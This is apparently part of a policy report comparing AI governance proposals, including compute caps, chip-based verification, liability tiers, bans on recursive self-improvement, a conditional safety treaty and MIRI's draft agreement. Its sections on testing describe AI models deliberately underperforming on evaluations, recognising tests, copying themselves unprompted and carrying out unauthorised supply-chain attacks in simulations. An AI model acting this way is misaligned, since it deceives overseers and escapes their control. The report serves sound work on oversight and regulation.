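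The first step would have had little effect on American companies in March 2025, when nobody had reached the limit. It would affect them more now, and Chinese companies could use the delay to catch up. The warning that the pause might end gives China some reason to cooperate, but it also gives American companies a reason to stay ready to resume.

The controls on chips are meant to make cheating difficult even for governments. The chips in a cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would stop unless a remote "governor", by default the company that sold them, regularly gave permission to continue. Manufacturers could also limit the size of a cluster by setting each chip to connect only with others on an approved list.

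Each chip would sign its messages with a secret cryptographic key. To check a chip's location, inspectors could send it a signal from a station at a known location and time the signed reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the station. A slow reply proves less, because the network may have caused the delay.

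Aguirre thinks existing chips could support a first version, though a robust one would need new designs. Several governors could share control, so that no single company or government could switch off a cluster. He acknowledges that the scheme would look a lot like nationalising computing within a country, but considers that safer than a merger between the government and the companies that own the most powerful AI.

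### Liability and risk tiers

Someone harmed by a product must often show that a company was at fault. Aguirre would apply strict liability to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so its developer would have to pay for harm even if the developer had been careful. The law already treats explosives this way. Liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the system would be liable, and they would have to divide the cost among themselves.

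Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A judge could also order a company to stop dangerous training before anyone was harmed.

A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, unable to do much without human involvement, or reliably safe. An agency or accredited auditor would have to approve the evidence. A developer could also qualify by keeping its compute at or below a tenth of the limits, and would need only credible estimates to show this.

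Aguirre would start with liability because regulation is slow. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. But a threat of lawsuits does not deter a company that expects to succeed, and no company could compensate the public for a catastrophe that destroyed it too. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks, and would add regulation in five tiers:

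| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
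| RT-4 | Above either compute limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AGI in the RT-3 tier could therefore be legal, but its developer would have to guarantee that people could control it and that it shared human values, which nobody yet knows how to do.

### Licensing, liability and the limits of both

Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take even more political will and international coordination. ControlAI wants officials to approve large models in advance. Aguirre would give companies a financial reason to hold back while governments set up a similar system. Aguirre's liability scheme includes criminal penalties, but ControlAI's American brief does not.

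Advance approval faces strong opposition in Washington. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2*, outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said in July 2026 that President Trump would never support formal licensing of AI. The Future of Life Institute reported that a June executive order instead created a voluntary 30-day review of certain advanced models before their release. Aguirre's upper tiers would meet the same opposition. Strict liability would not need a licensing agency, but Congress would have to pass it.

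Others would allow superintelligence but slow its development. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors want to spread the work over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would give society more time to prepare.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, argues that rules should apply to companies based on criteria such as their spending on AI research, rather than to particular models. A company then couldn't avoid regulation by keeping each model just under a threshold. Aguirre's counting method partly addresses this problem by adding up the compute of all the models that contribute to an answer, but it would not cover a company that kept its models separate. A rule based on spending could miss a small company that found a much cheaper method.

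Reasoning models create another difficulty because they use more compute after training to improve their answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this shift threatens rules that treat the scale of initial training as the main bottleneck. Miotti says the shift "challenges" such rules without invalidating them, and offers the test comparing AI with remote workers as a backup. Aguirre's plan covers reasoning models more directly, by counting the compute behind each answer and limiting how fast a model can run. But a model that stayed within both limits could still become more capable if researchers found better ways to use the same compute.

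Neither plan fully solves this last problem. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and concedes that a limit would soon stop being useful if the most capable models improved as quickly. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* similarly objected that monitoring large data centres does not easily block better algorithms.

Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Chips are also multiplying, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) cites forecasts that the world's AI computing capacity will grow a hundredfold by 2030. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a stricter regime, adapted from Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, that would also restrict research into more efficient methods. This would keep a compute limit effective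 longer, but governments would have to police what scientists study as well as which machines they use.

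## Can a law forbid AI that improves AI?

A compute limit weakens as researchers find better methods, and AI now helps them search for those methods. Several proposals would therefore forbid AI from improving AI, but such a ban is hard to word. If it covers every model that helps with research, it outlaws the coding assistants that AI companies use every day. A narrower ban on research done without human involvement may leave most of today's acceleration legal, because people still take part in the work.

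### The wordings on offer

*A Narrow Path* would forbid "found systems" from improving other AI. A found system is a program produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by a person, such as a neural network whose weights were set by training. Engineers could still improve AI with software they wrote themselves.

Chinese and Western scientists chose a different test in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says AI must not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as self-improvement. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the line, for example through tests or mathematical proofs.

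The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. FAR AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that they also presented the text to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, but this response did not commit China to anything.

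In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and two partners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. It asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but leaves the choice of lines to them. One of the organisers' examples would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

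The organisers credit this example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but it is weaker than the Beijing wording. The example requires a person to authorise the improvement but not to help with it, covers only significant improvements, and does not mention building new systems.

In the United States, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) in November 2026 and called for a "skinny bill" that would restrict it until people have better control. He thinks some Republicans might support this. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to his broader bill with Sanders. Reason reports that this bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The bill instead bans any system with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Its criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent.

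Representative Ro Khanna has planned another bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes it based on a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The bill would prohibit recursive self-improvement and bar models from independently altering their main goals or the controls people use to contain them and shut them down. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

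### Four cases

Suppose an AI company does four things:

- **Coding assistant:** A researcher asks a chatbot to fix a bug in the program that will train the next model.
- **Training data:** A model writes a million worked mathematics problems, and engineers train its successor on them.
- **Experiment design:** An agent decides which training methods to test, and researchers review the results each week.
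- **Automated loop:** AI invents methods, tests them, trains a successor and hands the work over to it. Managers approved the project but take no further part.

No court has interpreted any of the wordings, so the table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Wording | Coding assistant | Training data | Experiment design | Automated loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Probably banned | Banned | Probably banned | Banned |
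| Beijing statement | Legal | Legal | Legal if the researchers' part counts as assistance | Banned |
| Example in the Global Call | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal, because managers authorised it |
| Casar–Sanders bill | Banned if the model can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Same test | Same test | Banned |
| Khanna's summary | Probably legal | Unclear | Unclear | Banned until the agency approves |

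The chatbot in the first case is a found system, and fixing the training program may produce a better model. ControlAI could argue that its concern is improvement at machine speed, and that a person asking for help works at human speed. This argument is weaker when a model generates training data, because its output directly shapes another model's weights.

The Beijing and Global Call wordings differ most on the automated loop. A chief executive's signed approval of the loop would satisfy the Global Call's example but not the Beijing statement, which also requires human assistance, because nobody assists once the loop is running.

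The Casar–Sanders bill's clause on AI research bans models based on what they can do, regardless of how they are used. A bakery that ran a leading model on its own computer to write advertisements could possess a banned system. The clause would allow a small model that could only rephrase textbooks, even if a company used it to train a superintelligence, though the bill's other provisions might stop the company.

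The word "itself" creates a loophole. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a company making 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Together, the copies would design the next generation of AI without any of them needing to edit its own code. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. The Beijing statement would cover this scenario because it includes building new systems, but a company could argue that the Global Call's example does not cover it.

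The word "recursive" creates a timing problem for regulators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines the term so that improvement becomes recursive only when the improved system makes further improvements. A regulator who had to prove recursion might therefore have to wait until the improved model was already working on its successor. Khanna's agency could avoid this by requiring approval before the first round of improvement.

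### Too onerous or too weak

Soon after the release of *A Narrow Path*, a commenter argued that its rule against AI improving AI was not worth including. The commenter said the rule would address few dangers that the plan's other three rules missed, and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to help. The commenter preferred to keep the other three and rely more on responding to dangers as they appear.

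The authors replied that the definition of found systems greatly reduces the cost, because it covers a very small subset of AI activity and leaves most harmless software alone. Another commenter asked whether it would cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, since gradient descent (the standard training method) finds their weights. It would, so the definition protects ordinary software, but AI companies would lose the tools they most want to use.

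A commenter on the Global Call raised the opposite worry, that banning only fully autonomous research might hardly slow a lab down, because a person could approve whatever the AI proposed. The commenter noted that labs already use AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate models. The law would then need a measure of how autonomous a lab's research is. The commenter doubted that even a good measure would do more than delay superintelligence, and suggested limiting what agents can do on long real-world tasks, such as running a small business. This resembles ControlAI's comparison with remote workers, and a model could deliberately do badly on these tasks too.

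The Beijing wording seems the easiest of these to fix, because lawmakers could define "assistance". They might require a named researcher to understand each change to the training program and have the time and authority to reject it. This would slow the work to the pace of human review, so companies would press for a looser definition.

Even a strict definition of self-improvement would not rule out superintelligence. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Meta researchers Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI should do AI research together, from the first idea to the experiments. They consider this safer than AI improving itself and expect it to speed up research. The Beijing wording would allow such collaboration. A government that wanted to prevent superintelligence would also need to limit compute or capability. The 2025 MIRI draft goes further by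 restricting some kinds of research, whether people or machines do it.

Other proposals would monitor self-improvement instead of banning it. A bipartisan bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the federal government track it, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a June 2026 blueprint from a leading AI developer that would have a federal centre measure self-improvement and would override state AI laws. Measurement would help lawmakers write an enforceable ban, but it would not stop self-improvement in the meantime.

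Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who opposes slowing frontier research but suggested a rule for labs that want to slow down. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard wrote that the frontier would then stay still "by definition". But a rival could use the top model to build a better one, which would move the frontier.

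### Would AI avoid improving itself?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a more capable AI might threaten its predecessor for the same reasons that it might threaten people. This contradicts the common assumption that an AI would improve itself whatever its goal, since a more capable version would be better at achieving it. Salib writes of AI "fears" but says that the argument works even if the word is only a metaphor.

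An AI that makes paper clips might build a stronger AI to collect steel, and the steel collector might then dismantle the computers that run its maker. Giving both systems the same goal may not help. If each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the stronger one gains by eliminating the other. The first AI would therefore face its own alignment problem, and Salib thinks most of the difficulty remains even when an AI rewrites its own code.

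The conclusion depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version. An AI that could improve itself might go ahead if it did not recognise the danger, and could do so safely if it had solved alignment. Salib expects roughly human-level AI to recognise the danger before it can solve alignment, so he predicts that progress will plateau for a time, "at least if AIs have their way".

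Competition might still push AIs to improve themselves, as it pushes companies now. Salib replies, citing work in algorithmic game theory, that AIs may cooperate more easily than people. Joshua Gans used an earlier economic model, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), to reach the same conclusion that an AI would refrain from improving itself, but he assumed that an AI could improve itself only by creating specialised AIs and could not align them. Salib tries to avoid those assumptions.

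The argument barely affects a ban on developers using AI for research. In the first three cases above, a company decides to build the successor, and the model supplies code, data or plans. The model's interests would matter only if it refused or deliberately did poor work, and a developer would try to train it not to do either. Salib accepts that people could build superintelligence without help from AI, and he does not oppose careful regulation. The argument applies more to the automated loop, where no person chooses the next step, although a company still chose to start the loop.

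Progress has not plateaued so far, but this is only weak evidence against Salib's prediction, which is about AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, including the ability to recognise such a threat.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI may soon be able to advance itself without human involvement, according to Axios. At OpenAI, daily AI spending per researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes. Willison guesses that the steepest rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending shows how much researchers use AI but not how much faster they make progress.

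METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure how much Anthropic's AI research and development has sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

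The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9).

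Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower on messier work. Outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

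Uncertainty about how much AI speeds up research would matter in court. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. If a law banned AI that doubled the pace of research, a company and an inspector could disagree, based on the same data, about whether anyone had committed a crime. The Casar–Sanders bill uses the word "greatly" and gives no number, which leaves even more room for dispute.

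Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A law could likewise set its threshold low enough to apply before the research became dangerous, but people could still disagree about when a company had crossed it.

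Nobody knows how far the acceleration will go. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that researchers still lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

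A rule based on human involvement would not require measuring the pace of research, but it would be hard to enforce because inspectors would need to know what each code change did and who decided to make it. They cannot learn this by counting chips. Suppose a lab showed that people had steered or contributed to nine in ten of its code changes. Those changes would probably be legal under a rule like the Beijing statement's. The remaining tenth could include anything from corrected spelling to a better training method, so the percentage alone would not show whether the lab had broken the law.

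## How would a treaty that halts training only when danger is found work?

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let companies keep training unless government testers judged a model's risk unacceptable. A ban on self-improvement, by contrast, has to define the forbidden activity before anyone attempts it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed the treaty in TIME in November 2024, and Scholefield and colleagues set out its provisions in March 2025.

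### From company promises to a treaty

The idea builds on *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which the journal Science published in 2024. The paper asked AI companies to make "if-then" commitments, which name in advance the safety measures a company will take if tests find a particular dangerous capability in a model. Bengio and colleagues saw these commitments as a stopgap until governments could regulate. They also wanted laws that tighten automatically when AI advances quickly and relax when it slows.

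If-then commitments are now a key part of companies' safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security, limit the model's use and add real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

But a company can rewrite its own promises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Miotti objected in 2023 that such policies let a company break its own rules if it thought a competitor was creating unacceptable risk. Under the treaty, public bodies would decide when a model is too dangerous, and states would have to act on that decision. The treaty would also require a halt to training, whereas companies usually promise only more safeguards.

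### The procedure

1. **Threshold:** AI safety institutes set a compute threshold and revise it over time. It would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. Cloud companies verify who their customers are and report how much compute they use.
2. **Model audits:** Institutes or other public bodies test each model above the threshold during training, at intervals that the institutes approve. They can examine the model's inner workings, which may include its weights.
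3. **Security and governance audits:** Accredited private firms check whether the developer can protect the model from thieves and whether it manages risk properly. They also assess its "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry, where inspectors interview staff about their attitudes to safety.
4. **Safety case:** An institute may also require the developer to submit a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a stated level.
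5. **Pause:** If institutes find the risk unacceptable, states must make sure that development stops.

Suppose the institutes set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company starts a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's. With 100,000 H100s at half their peak speed, the run crosses the threshold on the third day and takes nearly 17 weeks. The institute tests the model every four weeks. The first two rounds find nothing unusual, but in the third, in week 12, the model copies itself to another machine in a simulated network without being asked.

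The institute now needs to find out how serious this is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report. A closer manual look takes another one to two weeks, and the deepest investigation, with outside experts, can take several more weeks. All three could easily take five weeks, and by then the company would have finished training.

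The treaty paper does not say whether training must stop in the meantime. If it must, one false alarm could delay the company by more than a month. If training can continue, the order to halt could arrive after the dangerous model exists. The company would also keep a copy of the model after the halt, so the security audit would matter even more. Scholefield and colleagues set no conditions for resuming training.

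### Why states might sign

The article in TIME argues that many people find an immediate pause politically unpalatable, because AGI may still be far off and AI can do a lot of good. A conditional promise requires less of a government that doubts the danger. Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, compared the debate over extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Someone who agrees with LeCun could still sign, expecting the halt would never come. AI built for a single task, such as finding new medicines, would be unaffected.

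The group wants the treaty in place early because another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might make AGI possible within a few months of training. Once the most powerful countries had signed, each would have reason to check that the others complied.

But states would find the promise to halt training harder to keep than to make. If an institute found danger, the leading country might have the world's most valuable AI and would have to stop while its rivals caught up to the same limit. A commenter on the paper's announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (Otto, 2025), compared this to the difficulty of getting large economies to accept meaningful limits on carbon.

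Companies have sometimes slowed training without a treaty. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI misbehaved. This is modest evidence that warning signs can change companies' behaviour, but the companies themselves chose when to slow down and by how much.

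### Who could order a halt?

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues counted safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The TIME article also names China, but the later paper says China has no official national institute. Five Chinese organisations, including the Shanghai AI Lab, together do similar work. Because the treaty needs China's participation, the Chinese government would have to choose one of them or create a new body.

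Most of these institutes can advise a government but cannot stop a company. Britain's AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and it calls its tests a "supplementary layer of oversight", according to techUK (2024), a trade association. The institute says its results help governments decide "if, when and how to intervene". The American institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, has tested models under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers, letting it demand access to large models and restrict their sale.

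Most signatories would therefore need new laws before an institute's finding could stop a training run. They would also have to trust each other's institutes, since Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. American and Chinese institutes would then each judge their own country's models, while both governments wanted their companies to win. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but they would leave each state to pause its own training runs.

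### What a test can show

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two assumptions behind many arguments that a model is safe, and the treaty relies on both. The first is that if a model does not show a dangerous ability in tests, it probably cannot use that ability to cause harm. The second is that testers will see warning signs before the danger appears.

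The British institute cannot certify that a model is safe because the science of testing is still too new. After a test, users may find better prompts, train the model further or connect it to new tools. A future model might also deliberately do badly on a test. The institute says it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to measure the most that a determined user could get out of a model.

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Luca Righetti, 2024) argues that a model that passes a test is not necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe. By 2024, AIs were matching biology PhD students on questions that a web search could not easily answer. That did not show that they could teach a beginner to make a weapon, because laboratory work also takes practical skill. Testers respond by designing harder tests, and sceptics can find new objections when AIs pass those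 too. An institute could therefore spend years collecting alarming results, none of which a government would accept as grounds for a halt.

Righetti suggests working backwards from a test that would persuade almost everyone. Non-experts would each get $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus. Half would have an AI mentor, and the rest could use only the internet. Even then, Righetti asks whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%. Governments could settle such questions before signing the treaty, but the trial would take up most of the 17-week training run. It would also provide little evidence about loss of control, which depends on what the model does on its own.

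An AI's failure on a test may be less reassuring than Righetti suggests. In one of Righetti's examples, Google's security researchers raised the score on a hacking test from 2% to 71% by using a newer model and a better testing setup. A low score can therefore reflect how the test was run as well as the model's limits.

Tests can still catch worrying behaviour. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. But a government would need to know how frequent such attacks must be to justify halting training.

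Testers can also run out of hard tasks. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still judged, based partly on information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

### What outside reviewers could establish about Anthropic

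Anthropic's 2026 report resembles the safety case that an institute might request. Its misalignment section contains eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Anthropic also admits in the report that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

METR staff assessed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. That reason becomes less reassuring as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident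 that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

A treaty institute should have more access than that. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an arrangement from October 2026 that is closer to what the treaty would require. But better access does not settle every dispute, since much of the unpublished evidence in METR's study of Anthropic's research pace still had several plausible interpretations.

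### Who has to prove what?

Under the treaty, an institute with doubts like these might be unable to show that a model is either dangerous or safe. The paper says that institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which suggests that the developer has to prove safety. But it requires a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that they have to prove danger. A safety case would make the developer's duty clearer, but it is optional.

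Miotti's 2023 plan required developers to prove that their models were safe. He reasoned that if auditors had to prove danger instead, they could act only after a model had a dangerous ability, which might be too late to prevent extinction. Bengio and colleagues would also make developers prove safety, as regulators do with makers of aircraft and medical devices. They argue that people who disagree about how far AI will advance could still accept this rule, because weak systems are easier to prove safe.

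The TIME article would similarly allow more general AI if the developer showed that the risk of losing control was below, "say, 0.002% per year", which it says is the limit accepted for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite an American goal of 0.01% a year for the risk of damage to a reactor's core, which is five times higher.

The larger problem is measuring such a small risk. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody has comparable figures for losing control of an AI. To demonstrate a risk of 0.002% a year from operating experience alone, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure, added up across all copies of the model. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions similar to those in which the copies had already run.

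Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone is ready to verify safety claims. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Cotra proposes that outside investigators gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators as well as the companies.

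For now, the treaty's effect would depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. If training may continue whenever the evidence is unclear, the treaty would probably stop very little. But if training must stop, the treaty would come close to a ban on the most capable models, since nobody can yet prove them safe, and governments would lose much of their reason to prefer it to a ban.

To avoid these outcomes, Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving a large safety margin. For example, if governments feared an AI that could run a year-long research project, they might halt training when a model could run a month-long one. They would need to agree on the margin, and researchers are divided over such limits. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant warned that a limit set too early could hold back useful AI. Another said that the more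 concrete a limit becomes, the less closely it matches the danger people fear.

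## How would the 2025 draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute work?

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025 would stop training at a fixed limit, whereas the conditional treaty would let companies train large models until testers found a danger. The agreement's fifteen articles are far more detailed than the 2023 drafts and cover chips and scientific research as well as training.

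The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict both compute and research into better AI methods, because restricting only one would let progress continue through the other. Member states would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory work towards it. They could keep using existing AI, and only member states could own large clusters of AI chips.

### Who would be in charge?

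An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, which would have to agree on every decision and would pay for the regular budget. They could add other countries to the council or invite them to its debates. Countries that joined without a council seat would have to follow the rules but would have no vote on them.

A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how people use them, classify research and test models. The council would appoint the body's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term and could dismiss that person early. Each council member could veto the body's decisions.

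The Director-General could change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. For example, if a new method made it possible to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the draft's cap, the Director-General could lower the cap to 10²³ that day. The lower cap would expire after 30 days unless both countries approved it, so either country could restore the old cap by doing nothing. The other country's inspectors could still refuse to approve individual training runs, which would reduce the risk from restoring the old cap.

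### What could companies still train?

The strictest of the draft's three limits applies to post-training, which is training done after a model's initial, general training, for example to make a chatbot better at reasoning.

| Compute used in the run | Training a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Needs the same approval |
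| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs the same approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much compute as the cap for new models allows. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the cap by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so governments could not take them back. The draft lets people keep using them, whereas Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have banned possessing them.

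The post-training limit is meant to stop people from improving these older models very much. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. Someone who downloaded DeepSeek-R1 could legally train it further with at most a fortieth of the compute used to make it.

A company would report its training code, data and expected compute use for any training run that needs approval. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The code could use only methods on a list kept by the technical body. During training, the body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's behaviour or abilities looked worrying.

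This procedure would apply in every member country. A French company training a translation model with 5 × 10²² FLOP would need permission from both US and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse without meeting a stated standard of evidence. Companies would also worry about their secrets, because although inspectors could not take data off-site, they could remember a rival's methods, and the technical body would share information about each run with both governments.

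Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models of that size to be safe with current methods, and because methods will probably improve before any agreement takes effect. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* is partly meant to help future negotiators who might change the numbers.

The paper describes the cap as slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025. That is true of efficient Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest American models used far more compute than the cap allows, so the agreement would drastically cut the compute their developers could use to train a model.

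The draft also specifies how to count operations in different number formats, which Miotti and Wasil's treaty left open. A company would count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher, so it could not make a run look smaller by switching formats.

### Moving chips into monitored sites

Inspectors cannot enforce these limits unless they know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would therefore have to be in a site its government had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

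The number 16 follows from the training limits. In 16-bit format, 16 H100s working at half their peak speed perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Without any inspector present, they would reach:

- 10²² FLOP, where approval becomes necessary, in about two weeks
- 10²³ FLOP, the post-training limit, in just under five months
- 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap on all training, in about four years

Scher and colleagues give half these times for the lowest and highest limits, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. Either way, the owner of a small cluster would find it impractical to break the total ban. Breaking the post-training limit would be much easier, and governments would have to learn of it from sales records, police work or an informer.

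Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, had fast connections to each other or worked together on a task. Two servers with eight H100s each would stay within the limit, but three in the same building would exceed it. Large data centres could generally stay where they were and keep their current owners. Smaller clusters might have to move to a larger site, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

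Each government would submit a list of its clusters, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. Governments would announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and then repair them in secret.

The largest clusters should be fairly easy to find. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts, and satellites can detect the buildings, power lines and waste heat. A cluster of sixteen draws only about 11 kilowatts, so governments would have to rely more on sales records, interviews, payments for surrendered chips and undercover operations against smugglers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000, gathered in one place, could complete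 a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours.

The draft is inconsistent about how long this search would take. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and move every covered cluster. The expected timeline in an appendix has monitoring in place on the first day for clusters of more than 10,000 H100s, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100, but allows two years for the rest.

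In those two years, an undeclared cluster of 100 H100s could complete three training runs at the cap, each taking about 230 days. With 2025 training methods, the resulting models would probably be weaker than DeepSeek-R1, so the delay would be tolerable if the agreement began soon. The delay would become more dangerous as methods improved.

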